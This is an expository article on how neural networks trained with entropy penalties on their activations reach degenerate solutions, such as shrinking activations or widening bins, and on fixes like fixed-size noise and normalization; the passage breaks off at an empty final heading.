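# Degenerate solutions when minimizing the entropy of neural network representations

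## What an entropy penalty on activations measures

An entropy penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that penalizes high entropy in the network's internal activations. Entropy, in the information-theoretic sense, is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which of its possible internal states the network is in. The rationale for the penalty is that a network with few internal states uses few concepts, which people may find easier to interpret and which may generalize better to new data. Training often produces degenerate solutions, which lower the penalty without giving the representation this simpler structure. Which degenerate solutions are possible depends on which entropy the penalty uses, because "entropy" can refer to several quantities that behave quite differently.

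### The loss and the hope behind it

A network processes an input in stages called layers. A layer consists of units, each of which outputs one number, its activation. A layer with d units therefore turns every input into a list of d numbers, that input's representation, written Z. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the hidden layers of language models, stacks these lists for N inputs into a table with N rows and d columns. Each measure of a layer's entropy reduces such a table to one number.

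Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower a task loss, such as the error in predicting a label or the next word. With an entropy penalty, the quantity to lower becomes

task loss + λ × (measured entropy of Z)

where λ is a positive number that the experimenter picks. The larger it is, the more task performance the network will give up for a bit of entropy.

The idea comes from two lines of research. The first is work on how networks generalize. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that each layer should keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input, and argued that a network needs this compression to generalize. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) surveyed the experiments and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization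 more convincing than the evidence for one. The second is interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internals represent. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) convert a language model's activations into a longer list of on/off units, reconstruct the activations from it, and penalize the units' entropy over each batch of 512 examples. They expect the penalty to produce sparse, independent features that people can name. On synthetic data built from r independent on/off directions, where the true entropy is r bits, their autoencoder gave an entropy close to r with the penalty and clearly above r without it.

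Results on networks' own layers are more mixed. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *VNE*, tried such a penalty on image classifiers. The penalty raised average accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points, when the test images came from a domain absent from training and the classifier was trained with a standard method. It lowered accuracy in every case they report where the classifier had to learn new classes from one or five examples, once by 18 points. Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, added a penalty to the next-word loss of a language model. Minimizing the plain weighted sum of the two often led to collapse, with entropy close to zero and worse predictions. Yu got better results by switching the penalty on and off during training.

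Some interpretability methods use "entropy" in yet another sense. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) penalizes the entropy of a set of weights over concepts, which is lowest when a single concept determines a class. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) converts the activations for one image into shares that sum to one and lowers the entropy of those shares, so that each image activates few attributes. It also raises the entropy of the batch average, so that different images activate different attributes. These entropies are computed across units or concepts, whereas the entropy of a representation is computed across inputs. For example, a layer that activates a different single unit for each of 64 equally frequent inputs has very low entropy across units for any one input, but 6 bits of entropy across inputs.

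### Four measures

One example can serve for all of them. A layer has two units and receives four equally frequent inputs, which produce the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1).

Shannon entropy applies to a variable with separate, countable values. If Z takes the value z with probability p(z), then

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

with the sum running over all values. This is the average number of bits it takes to name the value. It is never negative, and it depends only on how often the values occur, not on what they are. The example layer takes four values with probability ¼ each, so H(Z) = 2 bits.

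That last property makes the entropy hard to use in training. Computers store activations to many decimal places, so nearly every network gives each input in a dataset a different vector. The entropy of N inputs is then log₂ N whatever the network has learned, as both Geiger's survey and *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an analysis of low-precision networks, point out. For 1,000 inputs it is about 10 bits before, during and after training. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that for inputs that vary continuously, many common activation functions make the entropy infinite for almost every setting of the weights. On a finite dataset the entropy is finite but piecewise constant. It changes only when inputs with different vectors begin to share one, or inputs that shared a vector separate,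 so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A workable penalty therefore needs either a substitute for the entropy or, as with the on/off units of Cho and colleagues, a substitute for the gradient.

Differential entropy is the usual formula for continuous variables. It replaces probabilities by a density f and the sum by an integral:

h(Z) = −∫ f(z) log₂ f(z) dz

Four isolated points have no density, and by convention their differential entropy is minus infinity. The value is finite if the first unit varies evenly between −2 and 2 and the second, independently, between −1 and 1. The density is then 1/8 over a rectangle of area 8, and h(Z) = 3 bits. If the rectangle shrinks to an area of ½, h(Z) falls to −1 bit, although the layer still distinguishes inputs exactly as before. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured entropy in a wide range of language models.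 They rejected differential entropy because it has no lower bound and changes under linear maps. It also requires a guess at the shape of the distribution, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

Binned entropy gets back to countable values by force. One cuts each unit's range into intervals of fixed width, which divides the space of activations into cells, and computes the Shannon entropy of the cell that an input lands in:

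H_bin(Z) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of inputs in cell c. With intervals of width 1 centred on zero, the four example points land in four cells, and the binned entropy is 2 bits. With intervals of width 3, the activations 1 and −1 fall into the same interval, and it is 1 bit. With d units and m intervals per unit, it can never exceed d × log₂ m. Binned and differential entropy are close relatives: for narrow intervals of width w, the binned value is roughly h(Z) − d × log₂ w. The rectangle of area 8 contains 32 cells of width ½, which gives 5 bits, the 3 bits of differential entropy plus one for each unit.

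Binning each unit's activations into 50 intervals takes about 50 times the memory of the activations themselves, which makes it awkward at scale. Conklin and colleagues use a softer version. They scale every activation vector to length one, draw 100 random reference points on the unit sphere, and assign each vector partly to every point according to the angle between them. Their estimate is the Shannon entropy of the average assignment. It takes little compute and has a useful gradient, though they use it to measure models, not to train them. Because the vectors are scaled, the estimate depends only on their directions, not their original lengths.

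Spectral entropy, also called matrix-based or von Neumann entropy, starts from geometry and not from probabilities of values. Find the principal directions of the representation, the perpendicular axes along which the activations spread most, then next most, and so on. Let s₁, s₂, … be the share of the total energy (the sum of squared activations) that falls on each. Then

S(Z) = −Σ sⱼ log₂ sⱼ

In matrix terms, the shares are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ divided by their sum. Skean et al. and Yu use ZZᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and a family of entropies that includes this one. Subtracting the average activation vector first turns energy into variance. In the example, the averages are already zero and the energies along the two axes are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and S(Z) = 0.72 bits. The exponential of a spectral entropy is an effective rank, a measure of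 how many directions the activations use. Here it is 2^0.72, or about 1.65 out of 2.

Kim and colleagues scale each vector to length one, then show that spectral entropy lies between zero and log d and is at most the logarithm of the ordinary rank. They also note that it is a lower bound on Shannon entropy. This bound can be very loose. For example, a thousand inputs at distinct points on one line through the origin have a spectral entropy of zero and a Shannon entropy of about 10 bits.

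### The whole layer and its separate units

H(Z) for a whole layer is a joint entropy, computed over combinations of activations. Many penalties instead add up the entropies of the individual units, H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) + …. This sum equals the joint entropy if the units are statistically independent and exceeds it otherwise. For example, if two on/off units always have the same value and each is on half the time, the joint entropy is 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits.

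Using the sum is mostly a practical choice. A layer of d on/off units has 2^d possible states, and no batch comes near to covering them. An entropy estimate made by counting states in a batch of 512 examples cannot exceed log₂ 512 = 9 bits, however high the layer's true entropy is. But 512 examples are enough to easily estimate how often a single unit is on.

Cho and colleagues use the sum of the units' entropies and try to make it equal the joint entropy by also penalizing the covariance between every pair of units. (As printed, their formula includes only −x log₂ x for a unit that is on in a share x of the batch and omits the matching term for 1 − x, so a unit that is on half the time adds half a bit instead of one.) Removing pairwise correlation brings the sum closer to the joint entropy but does not guarantee equality. For example, if two units are independent fair coin flips and a third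 is on exactly when they differ, every pair is uncorrelated, but the sum is 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2.

The sum of the units' entropies also depends on how the representation is oriented relative to the units' axes. In the example layer, each unit takes two values, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as the joint entropy. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees gives each unit four values, roughly ±0.71 and ±2.12, which raises the sum to 4 bits while the joint entropy stays at 2.

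| Measure | Multiply all activations by a nonzero constant | Rotate the layer | Apply a general invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, whole layer | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Shannon entropy, summed over units | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Differential entropy | changes, unless the constant is ±1 | unchanged | can change |
| Binned entropy, fixed width | can change | can change | can change |
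| Spectral entropy | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

The example illustrates most of these entries. With intervals of width 3, the rotation raises the binned entropy from 1 bit to 2, and halving all the original activations lowers it from 1 bit to 0. Doubling only the second unit, an invertible map, makes the energy shares equal and raises the spectral entropy from 0.72 bits to 1.

These differences matter when someone justifies a penalty on one entropy with an argument about another. Yu, for example, derives a bound on generalization error that grows with the Shannon entropy of a layer, but penalizes spectral entropy during training. An invertible linear map can lower spectral entropy without changing Shannon entropy, so lowering spectral entropy does not necessarily tighten the bound.

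### The deterministic information bottleneck

In its cleanest form the idea behind the penalty needs one more quantity. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. For a label Y and a representation Z it is

I(Y;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y)

where H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains in Z, on average, once the label is known. Suppose that in the example layer the label depends only on the sign of the first unit. Knowing the label leaves two of the four vectors possible, so H(Z|Y) = 1 bit and I(Y;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is all there is to know about a two-way label.

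Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, proposed choosing the representation that minimizes

H(Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β, which is not negative, sets how much a bit of information about the label is worth in bits of entropy. The older information bottleneck has I(X;Z), the information about the input X, in place of H(Z). Strouse and Schwab's reason for the switch was that I(X;Z) measures the cost of communicating and H(Z) the cost of representing, the quantity that neuroscientists had in mind when they proposed that the brain reduces redundancy. The two objectives differ by H(Z|X), the randomness in the step from input to representation. An ordinary network has no such randomness, so for it they coincide, as Amjad and Geiger note.

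The link to the penalized loss is short. Take as task loss the cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting labels. If the later layers make the best possible use of Z, it equals H(Y) − I(Y;Z). Adding λH(Z) gives

H(Y) + λ [H(Z) − (1/λ) I(Y;Z)]

and since H(Y) is fixed by the data, this is the bottleneck objective with β = 1/λ. In the example, a layer that stops distinguishing inputs by the second unit lowers the objective from 2 − β to 1 − β, a saving of one bit at no cost to the label.

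Strouse and Schwab restrict the objective to discrete representations. They point out that when Z is continuous, its entropy has no lower bound, so for every β the best solution is to map every input to the same value. Their objective therefore correctly expresses the aim only when Z is discrete, but in that case the exact entropy provides no usable gradient for training an ordinary network.

### Degenerate solutions and real changes of structure

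Degenerate solutions come in two kinds, which differ in what the task loss can do about them.

A function-preserving change alters the activations at a layer but leaves the network's outputs the same. For example, dividing every activation in a layer by 10 and multiplying every outgoing weight by 10 leaves the next layer's input unchanged. More generally, if A is an invertible matrix and W holds the weights leading out of the layer, one can replace the activations Z by AZ and W by WA⁻¹, because WA⁻¹AZ = WZ. Division by a positive constant works even for ReLU units, which pass positive values through and output zero otherwise, but an arbitrary A requires a layer without such a nonlinearity. These changes do not affect the task loss, so any resulting reduction in the entropy penalty lowers the total loss by the same amount.

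An information-destroying change makes the representation identical for inputs it used to distinguish. Tishby and Zaslavsky stress that later layers cannot recover information about the label once a layer has lost it, so the change raises the task loss if the label depended on the lost distinction. Whether this increase outweighs the drop in the entropy penalty depends on λ.

Both descriptions also fit the changes that a penalty's designers want, so neither is enough to show that a change is bad. Two outcomes count as a real change of structure.

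Entropy can fall because the layer drops distinctions the task does not need. In the example layer, if the first unit gives the label, setting the second unit to zero for all inputs lowers H(Z) from 2 bits to 1 and leaves I(Y;Z) at 1 bit. Setting the first unit to zero instead also lowers H(Z) to 1 bit, but reduces I(Y;Z) to zero. The entropy term falls by the same amount in both cases, so only the information about the label distinguishes the useful simplification from the degenerate one.

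In the other real change, the layer keeps the same distinctions but rearranges them so that each unit, or each direction, carries one. The rotated example layer mixes its two distinctions across both units. Rotating it back gives each unit one distinction and lowers the summed entropy from 4 bits to 2. If the next layer's weights compensate, the network's outputs stay the same, and the layer becomes easier to interpret unit by unit.

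A gain of this sort leaves the joint Shannon entropy unchanged. Amjad and Geiger illustrate the general point with a network that has a single output and two classes of input. In one version, the outputs for the two classes lie on either side of ½, and in the other they alternate along the line. A single threshold separates the classes only in the first version, yet both versions score the same on the bottleneck objective. To reward the first arrangement, a measure must depend on how the representation lies in space, as the sum of the units' entropies or a binned entropy does. But such measures also respond to rescaling, stretching or rotation that does not usefully rearrange the representation.

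Even a successful rearrangement may not produce one readable concept per unit. For a given joint entropy, the summed entropy is lowest when the units are independent, and the concepts people use are often not independent. Amjad and Geiger give the example of an object's size and weight.

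## Lowering entropy by shrinking the activations

A network can lower a layer's differential entropy without limit by multiplying the layer's activations by a small number and the next layer's weights by the inverse. The outputs stay the same, and the layer is no easier to interpret. Shannon entropy and spectral entropy do not respond to a common factor, but practical penalties often use differential entropy, an approximation to it, or some simpler measure of the activations' size, and shrinking lowers all of these. (It can also lower a binned entropy with intervals of fixed width.)

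### The scaling identity

Suppose Z has k dimensions and density f, and let a be any nonzero number. Multiplying by a turns a region of volume V into one of volume |a|ᵏV that contains the same probability, so the density of aZ is f divided by |a|ᵏ at the corresponding points. Differential entropy is the average of −log₂ of the density, and dividing the density by |a|ᵏ adds k log₂|a| to this average:

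h(aZ) = h(Z) + k log₂|a|

The rectangle in the previous section had an area of 8 and an entropy of 3 bits. Halving both units' activations reduces the area to 2 and the entropy to 1 bit, a loss of one bit per unit. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A instead of the number a, the added term is log₂|det A|, where |det A| is the factor by which A multiplies volumes.

In a layer with 128 dimensions, dividing all activations by 10 lowers the entropy by 128 × log₂ 10, or about 425 bits. Multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 keeps the outputs the same.

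This is much larger than a typical task loss. With ten equally frequent classes, a network that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so learning the task perfectly lowers the loss by 3.3 bits. With λ = 0.01, shrinking the layer tenfold lowers the total loss by 4.25 bits. The network can do both, and the incentive to shrink never weakens, because each further tenfold reduction lowers the entropy by another 425 bits.

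### Which rescalings are free

Whether the next layer can compensate exactly depends on the operations between the two sets of weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the weight changes that leave a network's output the same for every input. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the exact rescalings in transformers, the architecture of most language models. The table draws on both papers.

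| Activations under the penalty | Rescaling that leaves the outputs the same | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a linear map that feeds another linear map | any invertible matrix | the second map can include the inverse |
| ReLU units | a positive factor for each unit | ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) if c > 0 |
| Tanh units | only changes of sign | tanh levels off at −1 and 1 |
| GELU units | none | GELU(cx) differs from c GELU(x) |
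| Hidden units of a SwiGLU layer | a nonzero factor for each unit | each activation is a product with one linear factor |
| Inputs to batch normalization | a positive factor for each unit | the next step divides each unit by its standard deviation |
| Inputs to layer normalization | one positive factor for all units | the next step divides each vector by its own standard deviation |

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It turns 1 into 0.84. If the network divides the input by 10 before applying GELU and multiplies the output by 10, the result is 0.54. Shrinking therefore changes what the network computes, which can raise the task loss and so discourage shrinking. The size of this effect depends on how much the network relies on the nonlinearity. For small inputs, tanh(x) is close to x and GELU(x) is close to x/2,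 so strong shrinking makes either kind of unit practically linear. This raises the task loss only a little if the unit was already working in its linear range.

SwiGLU layers, which many recent language models use, have no such protection. Each hidden unit multiplies a nonlinear "gate" by a linear function of the input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule that one can multiply the linear functions by any invertible diagonal matrix, without changing the gates, and cancel the effect in the layer's output weights.

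Scaling units by unequal factors can also lower spectral entropy. In the four-input example, dividing only the second unit's activations by 10 raises the ratio of the energies from 4:1 to 400:1 and lowers the spectral entropy from 0.72 bits to about 0.03. If a linear map follows, its weights can offset the scaling, so the outputs need not change.

The network doesn't need to compensate when it shrinks activations that feed into a normalization layer. This applies to the main stream of activations in many transformers, to which every block adds its output. If each block and the final output step normalize their inputs from the stream, the network can shrink the initial embeddings and everything the blocks add by the same factor without changing its predictions. This stops working once the activations become tiny, because implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing,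 to avoid division by zero.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, multiplies "queries" by "keys" to compare them. Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves these products unchanged, so training can easily lower a penalty on the entropy of the queries alone by shrinking the queries and enlarging the keys. This doesn't lower a penalty on the entropy of both if they have the same number of dimensions, because the entropy of the keys rises by as much as that of the queries falls. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, rule out most rotations of queries and keys but still allow one such scaling factor per attention head.

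### What shrinking does to training

Without an entropy penalty, the loss is constant along all these directions. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out that optimization can drift along them, changing the scale of a ReLU network's layers without improving the function it computes. Adding a penalty on differential entropy makes the loss fall as the activations shrink.

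Two networks that compute the same function may still learn differently. Dividing a layer's incoming weights by 10 makes their gradients ten times larger, and multiplying the outgoing weights by 10 makes theirs ten times smaller. Relative to the size of the weights, a step of plain gradient descent is then 100 times larger for the incoming weights and 100 times smaller for the outgoing ones. Kim rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a partly trained language model with 124 million parameters. The validation loss barely changed when training restarted, but after further training the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.78 higher than that of an untouched copy. Periodically rebalancing the pairs removed nearly all of this difference. So a penalty that shrinks a layer's activations early in training may hurt task performance by changing how the optimizer updates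 the weights.

### Penalties on the size of activations

Some methods penalize the sum of the activations' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2) instead of their entropy. Multiplying the activations by a constant a multiplies the L1 penalty by |a| and the L2 penalty by a². Unlike differential entropy, these penalties can't fall below zero, but a network can bring them arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking its activations, without losing any information.

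People who train sparse autoencoders have dealt with this problem for years. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns a model's activations into a long list of features and a decoder that reconstructs the activations from the list. An L1 penalty on the features is meant to keep most of them at zero for any given input. Suppose three features have the values 3, 0 and 1, so the L1 penalty is 4. Dividing the values by 100 lowers the penalty to 0.04, but two features are still active, and a decoder with weights 100 times larger gives the same reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, writes this as Dⱼzⱼ = (cDⱼ)(zⱼ/c), where Dⱼ is the decoder's vector for feature j and zⱼ is the feature's value. It recommends reporting the lengths of the decoder vectors when comparing sparse autoencoders.

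Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the length of every decoder vector at one during training. They also measure sparsity by counting active features, which scaling can't affect. With the lengths fixed, the autoencoder can't make up for smaller activations by lengthening the decoder vectors, but the penalty still favours small values. In their simplest example, a single feature should have the value 1, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the autoencoder reconstructs half of what it should, with the same number of features active as before. Shrinking now makes the reconstruction less accurate, so it stops at a definite point.

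Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, point out that other smooth approximations of the number of active features can also be lowered by shrinking the activations. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. They mention fixing the weight norms or keeping only the few largest activations as alternatives.

A weight penalty also stops the shrinking under differential entropy, but where it stops has little to do with structure. Suppose the loss includes μ times the sum of squared weights, and the squares of the outgoing weights add up to V. After shrinking by a factor a, the outgoing weights cost μV/a², while the entropy term, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm, each about 1.44 bits), contributes λk ln a. The incoming weights cost less and less and can be ignored when a is small. The total is lowest near

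a² = 2μV / (λk)

With k = 128, V = 128, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, a is about 0.14, and the layer has lost roughly 360 bits of entropy. Doubling λ would lower the entropy by another 64 bits. A plot of entropy against λ would show a smooth, plausible curve even if the layer's structure were identical at every value of λ.

### Adding noise of a fixed size

Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A small convolutional network turned each image into a 128-dimensional representation, and a linear layer, the decoder, used that to compute scores for the ten digits. They trained the network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they normalized the representation and scaled it down to lower its entropy, then rescaled the decoder's weights to compensate, so that the network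 still computed the same function.

The entropy kept falling and the error rate did not change, until the activations became so small that floating-point arithmetic began to fail. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep their full relative precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the entropy of 128 activations that start near 1 can fall by about 16,000 bits before they lose precision.

Kirsch and colleagues did the rescaling by hand, so the experiment shows that the solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. They expect that it does, and that naively minimizing the entropy of a continuous representation always makes the activations vanish and the predictions useless.

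In a second version of the experiment, they added random noise to the representation before passing it to the decoder. With this noise, the error rate rose gradually as the entropy approached zero.

They chose the noise so that its own differential entropy is zero. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is zero when σ² = 1/(2πe), or about 0.059. The standard deviation is then about 0.24. If Ẑ is the encoder's output and ε is independent noise of this kind in every dimension, the decoder receives Z = Ẑ + ε. Adding independent noise to a variable can't give a result with less entropy than the noise has, so

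h(Z) ≥ h(ε) = 0

The penalty now has a floor. The entropy also acquires a clear meaning. If the encoder has no other randomness, the noise is the only thing about Z that the input X leaves undetermined, so

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(ε) = h(Z)

The entropy of the noisy representation equals the information it carries about the input, so as the entropy approaches zero, so does the information available to the decoder. The decoder needs at least 3.3 bits to tell ten equally frequent digits apart without error.

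The noise works because its size is fixed. The decoder can still multiply its weights by 1/a, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal:

(W/a)(aẐ + ε) = WẐ + Wε/a

If the activations shrink tenfold, the noise grows tenfold relative to them by the time it reaches the next layer. A single unit with Gaussian activations whose standard deviation is ten times that of the noise carries ½ log₂(1 + 10²), or 3.3 bits, of information about the input. After a tenfold reduction it carries half a bit, and after another, less than a hundredth of a bit. Without the noise, the differential entropy would fall by 3.3 bits with each reduction, but the information would not change.

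Kirsch and colleagues chose noise with zero entropy for convenience. They say that Gaussian noise of any size would work, but that zero-entropy noise is attractive because it preserves the usual inequalities of discrete entropy. In effect, the noise sets a unit of length for the activations. The network could make the noise negligible by making its activations very large, but this would increase the entropy penalty.

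They got similar results with larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tried an L2 penalty and two penalties on the logarithm of the units' variances, all of which limit the entropy from above. With noise, stronger penalties reduced the information about the input and eventually hurt predictions, which is the trade-off an entropy penalty is meant to create. Without noise, the L2 penalty had a very weak effect. They suspect that rounding errors may eventually act as a natural source of noise, but that much stronger penalties might then be needed to get the same result.

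Noise also changes which solution is best. The deterministic information bottleneck assigns each input to exactly one cluster, but with noise the clusters overlap. This may be a disadvantage for anyone who wants a small set of clearly separated concepts.

### Two objections to the exact objective

One alternative to minimizing differential entropy is to return to the original bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), which doesn't change when the activations are rescaled. Amjad and Geiger have two objections to using it on deterministic networks.

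The mutual information I(X;Z) can't guide the training of a network without noise, because it is usually infinite for continuous inputs and piecewise constant on a finite dataset. The infinite case also shows that differential entropy has little to do with information in such a network. Dividing the activations of a 128-dimensional layer by ten lowers the differential entropy h(Z) by 425 bits, while I(X;Z) remains infinite.

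Their other objection, that invertible changes of the representation don't affect the objective, applies to robustness as well as to simple decision rules. In one of their examples, inputs of the first class have a first coordinate between 0 and ½ and a second coordinate near 0. Inputs of the second class have a first coordinate near 0 and a second coordinate between ½ and 1. A network that outputs the sum of the coordinates puts the two classes next to each other, so a little noise in the input can cause an error. A network that outputs only the second coordinate leaves a gap of almost ½ between them. The objective gives both networks the same score. An objective that is completely unaffected by scaling may also fail to measure much of what people want from a simpler representation.

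Amjad and Geiger discuss several remedies:

- Compute the objective on the network's decision, for example on whether an output exceeds ½. This makes it finite and favours outputs that a simple rule can read. But it is still piecewise constant, and it does nothing for robustness.
- Treat the outputs as probabilities of the classes. The objective then has a useful gradient, though the compression term adds little, since there are only as many possible decisions as classes.
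- Add noise inside the network, as Kirsch and colleagues do. This makes I(X;Z) finite and can favour compact, well-separated clusters.
- Keep the network as it is and replace the terms of the objective, for example by computing them from rounded or noisy copies of the activations.

Shrinking becomes a problem again with the last remedy, where the noise enters only the calculation of the penalty and the later layers receive clean activations. The network can then shrink its activations until the noise swamps them in that calculation, without hurting its predictions. Amjad and Geiger therefore require the noise or the rounding to adapt to the representation, so that the noise shrinks with the activations and simple scaling gains nothing. Kirsch and colleagues instead keep the noise at a fixed size, which suits noise that the later layers receive, because shrinking the activations then damages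 the predictions.

### Entropy of activation shares

Another way to remove the effect of scale is to divide each activation by the sum of all activations in the layer, which cancels any common factor. If the activations aᵢ are not negative, the shares pᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ add up to one, and one can compute −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ as if they were probabilities. This is an entropy across units for a single input, not across inputs.

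A constant added to every activation does not cancel when each activation is divided by their sum to give its share. *Opening the Black Box* (Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger, 2024) gives the example of the word "HELLO", which is (8, 5, 12, 12, 15) when written as the letters' positions in the alphabet. In ASCII, the standard computer code for text, each number is 64 larger, giving (72, 69, 76, 76, 79). Both vectors spell the same word, but the entropy of the shares is 1.549 nats for the first and 1.608 for the second. The second is close to the maximum of ln 5 = 1.609 because the added constant makes the shares nearly equal.

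A network that minimizes this entropy would go in the other direction. Subtracting 5 from each of the original numbers gives (3, 0, 7, 7, 10), with an entropy of 1.312 nats. If a linear map follows, its bias (the constant it adds to the weighted sum of its inputs) can make up for the missing 5, so the network's output need not change. Even a ReLU layer can do this with units whose activations never fall below 5. One of the five units now appears inactive for this input, although the representation contains the same information as before.

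Thurn and colleagues wanted to measure how much information about the input survives in each layer of an untrained network. To avoid artefacts caused by the scale of the activations, they trained small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the input from each layer, and computed entropies on the reconstructions instead of the activations. This lets them compare all layers in the units of the input. The method requires extra networks, and its results depend on how well those networks reconstruct the input.

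### Softmax linear units

A network can also shrink and restore activations when there is no entropy penalty at all. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic wanted language models whose individual units are easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's hidden layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a vector into positive shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest entries. SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax share, so it keeps activations concentrated in one unit and suppresses those spread over many. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This was meant to push the network to give each feature its own unit.

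On its own, SoLU seemed to make units much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization right after it removed the loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues had added it to improve optimization, but they came to suspect that it helped partly by letting features that SoLU had suppressed grow back, because normalization undoes any overall shrinking of a vector. For example, SoLU turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again. The denominator of the softmax, which does the shrinking, has no effect on the normalized output.

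The units did look more interpretable before the normalization. Without knowing which model a unit came from, evaluators spent a minute or two on the texts that activated it most strongly and judged whether one explanation covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. With SoLU, the share of such units rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the model with neither change and the model with both, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole improvement.

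Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test because it reveals little about a unit's weak activations, where suppressed features would be. They had found signs of such features in a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that unrelated words were much more common among the weak activations after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, though the difference was large. The evaluators had judged the units by their activations before the normalization, while the later layers used the activations after it.

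## Bins that are too wide to see the activations

A network can lower its binned entropy without discarding any information by making its activations small compared with the bins. Once all of a unit's activations lie in one bin, its binned entropy is zero, even if the unit still distinguishes many inputs. Most of the evidence on this comes from measuring networks trained without an entropy penalty. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether networks compress their inputs during ordinary training, and much of the disagreement results from the choice of bins.

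### Shrinking the activations and widening the bins

As noted earlier, the binned entropy of a single unit with narrow bins of width w is about

H_bin(Z) ≈ h(Z) − log₂ w

because the bin around a value z has a probability of about f(z)w, where f is the density. Multiplying the activations by a adds log₂|a| to h(Z), so the result becomes h(Z) − log₂(w/|a|). The original activations would have the same binned entropy with bins of width w/|a|. Geiger points out this equivalence, and it holds even when the bins are wide and the formula fails. Shrinking the activations tenfold and making the bins ten times wider (while keeping one edge or one centre at zero) put exactly the same inputs together.

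A Gaussian unit with variance 1 has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πe), or 2.05 bits. Bins of width 0.1 add 3.32 bits, for a binned entropy of about 5.4 bits. If the network shrinks the activations a hundredfold, the same sum gives −1.27 bits, but a binned entropy can't be negative. The true value depends on where the bins lie. If a bin is centred on zero, it extends five standard deviations to either side and contains all but about one in 1.7 million activations, so the entropy is almost zero. If a bin edge lies at zero, half of the activations fall on each side and the entropy is about 1 bit.

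| Standard deviation of the activations | Formula | Bin centred on zero | Bin edge at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.37 bits | 5.37 bits | 5.37 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.05 bits | 2.10 bits | 2.10 bits |
| 0.05 | 1.05 bits | 1.24 bits | 1.27 bits |
| 0.01 | −1.27 bits | 0.00 bits | 1.00 bit |

The information is the same in every row, since the next layer can multiply the activations by 100 and recover the original values.

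This limits the damage compared with differential entropy, which shrinking can lower without limit. A penalty that adds up the binned entropies of 128 such units can fall from 687 bits to nearly zero, and further shrinking gains nothing. If the bins have an edge at zero, shrinking alone stops at 128 bits. In a layer without a nonlinearity, the network can remove those remaining bits by adding 0.05 to every activation, which moves them all to the middle of a bin. It can then cancel the effect of this shift by adjusting the next layer's biases.

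### Compression during ordinary training

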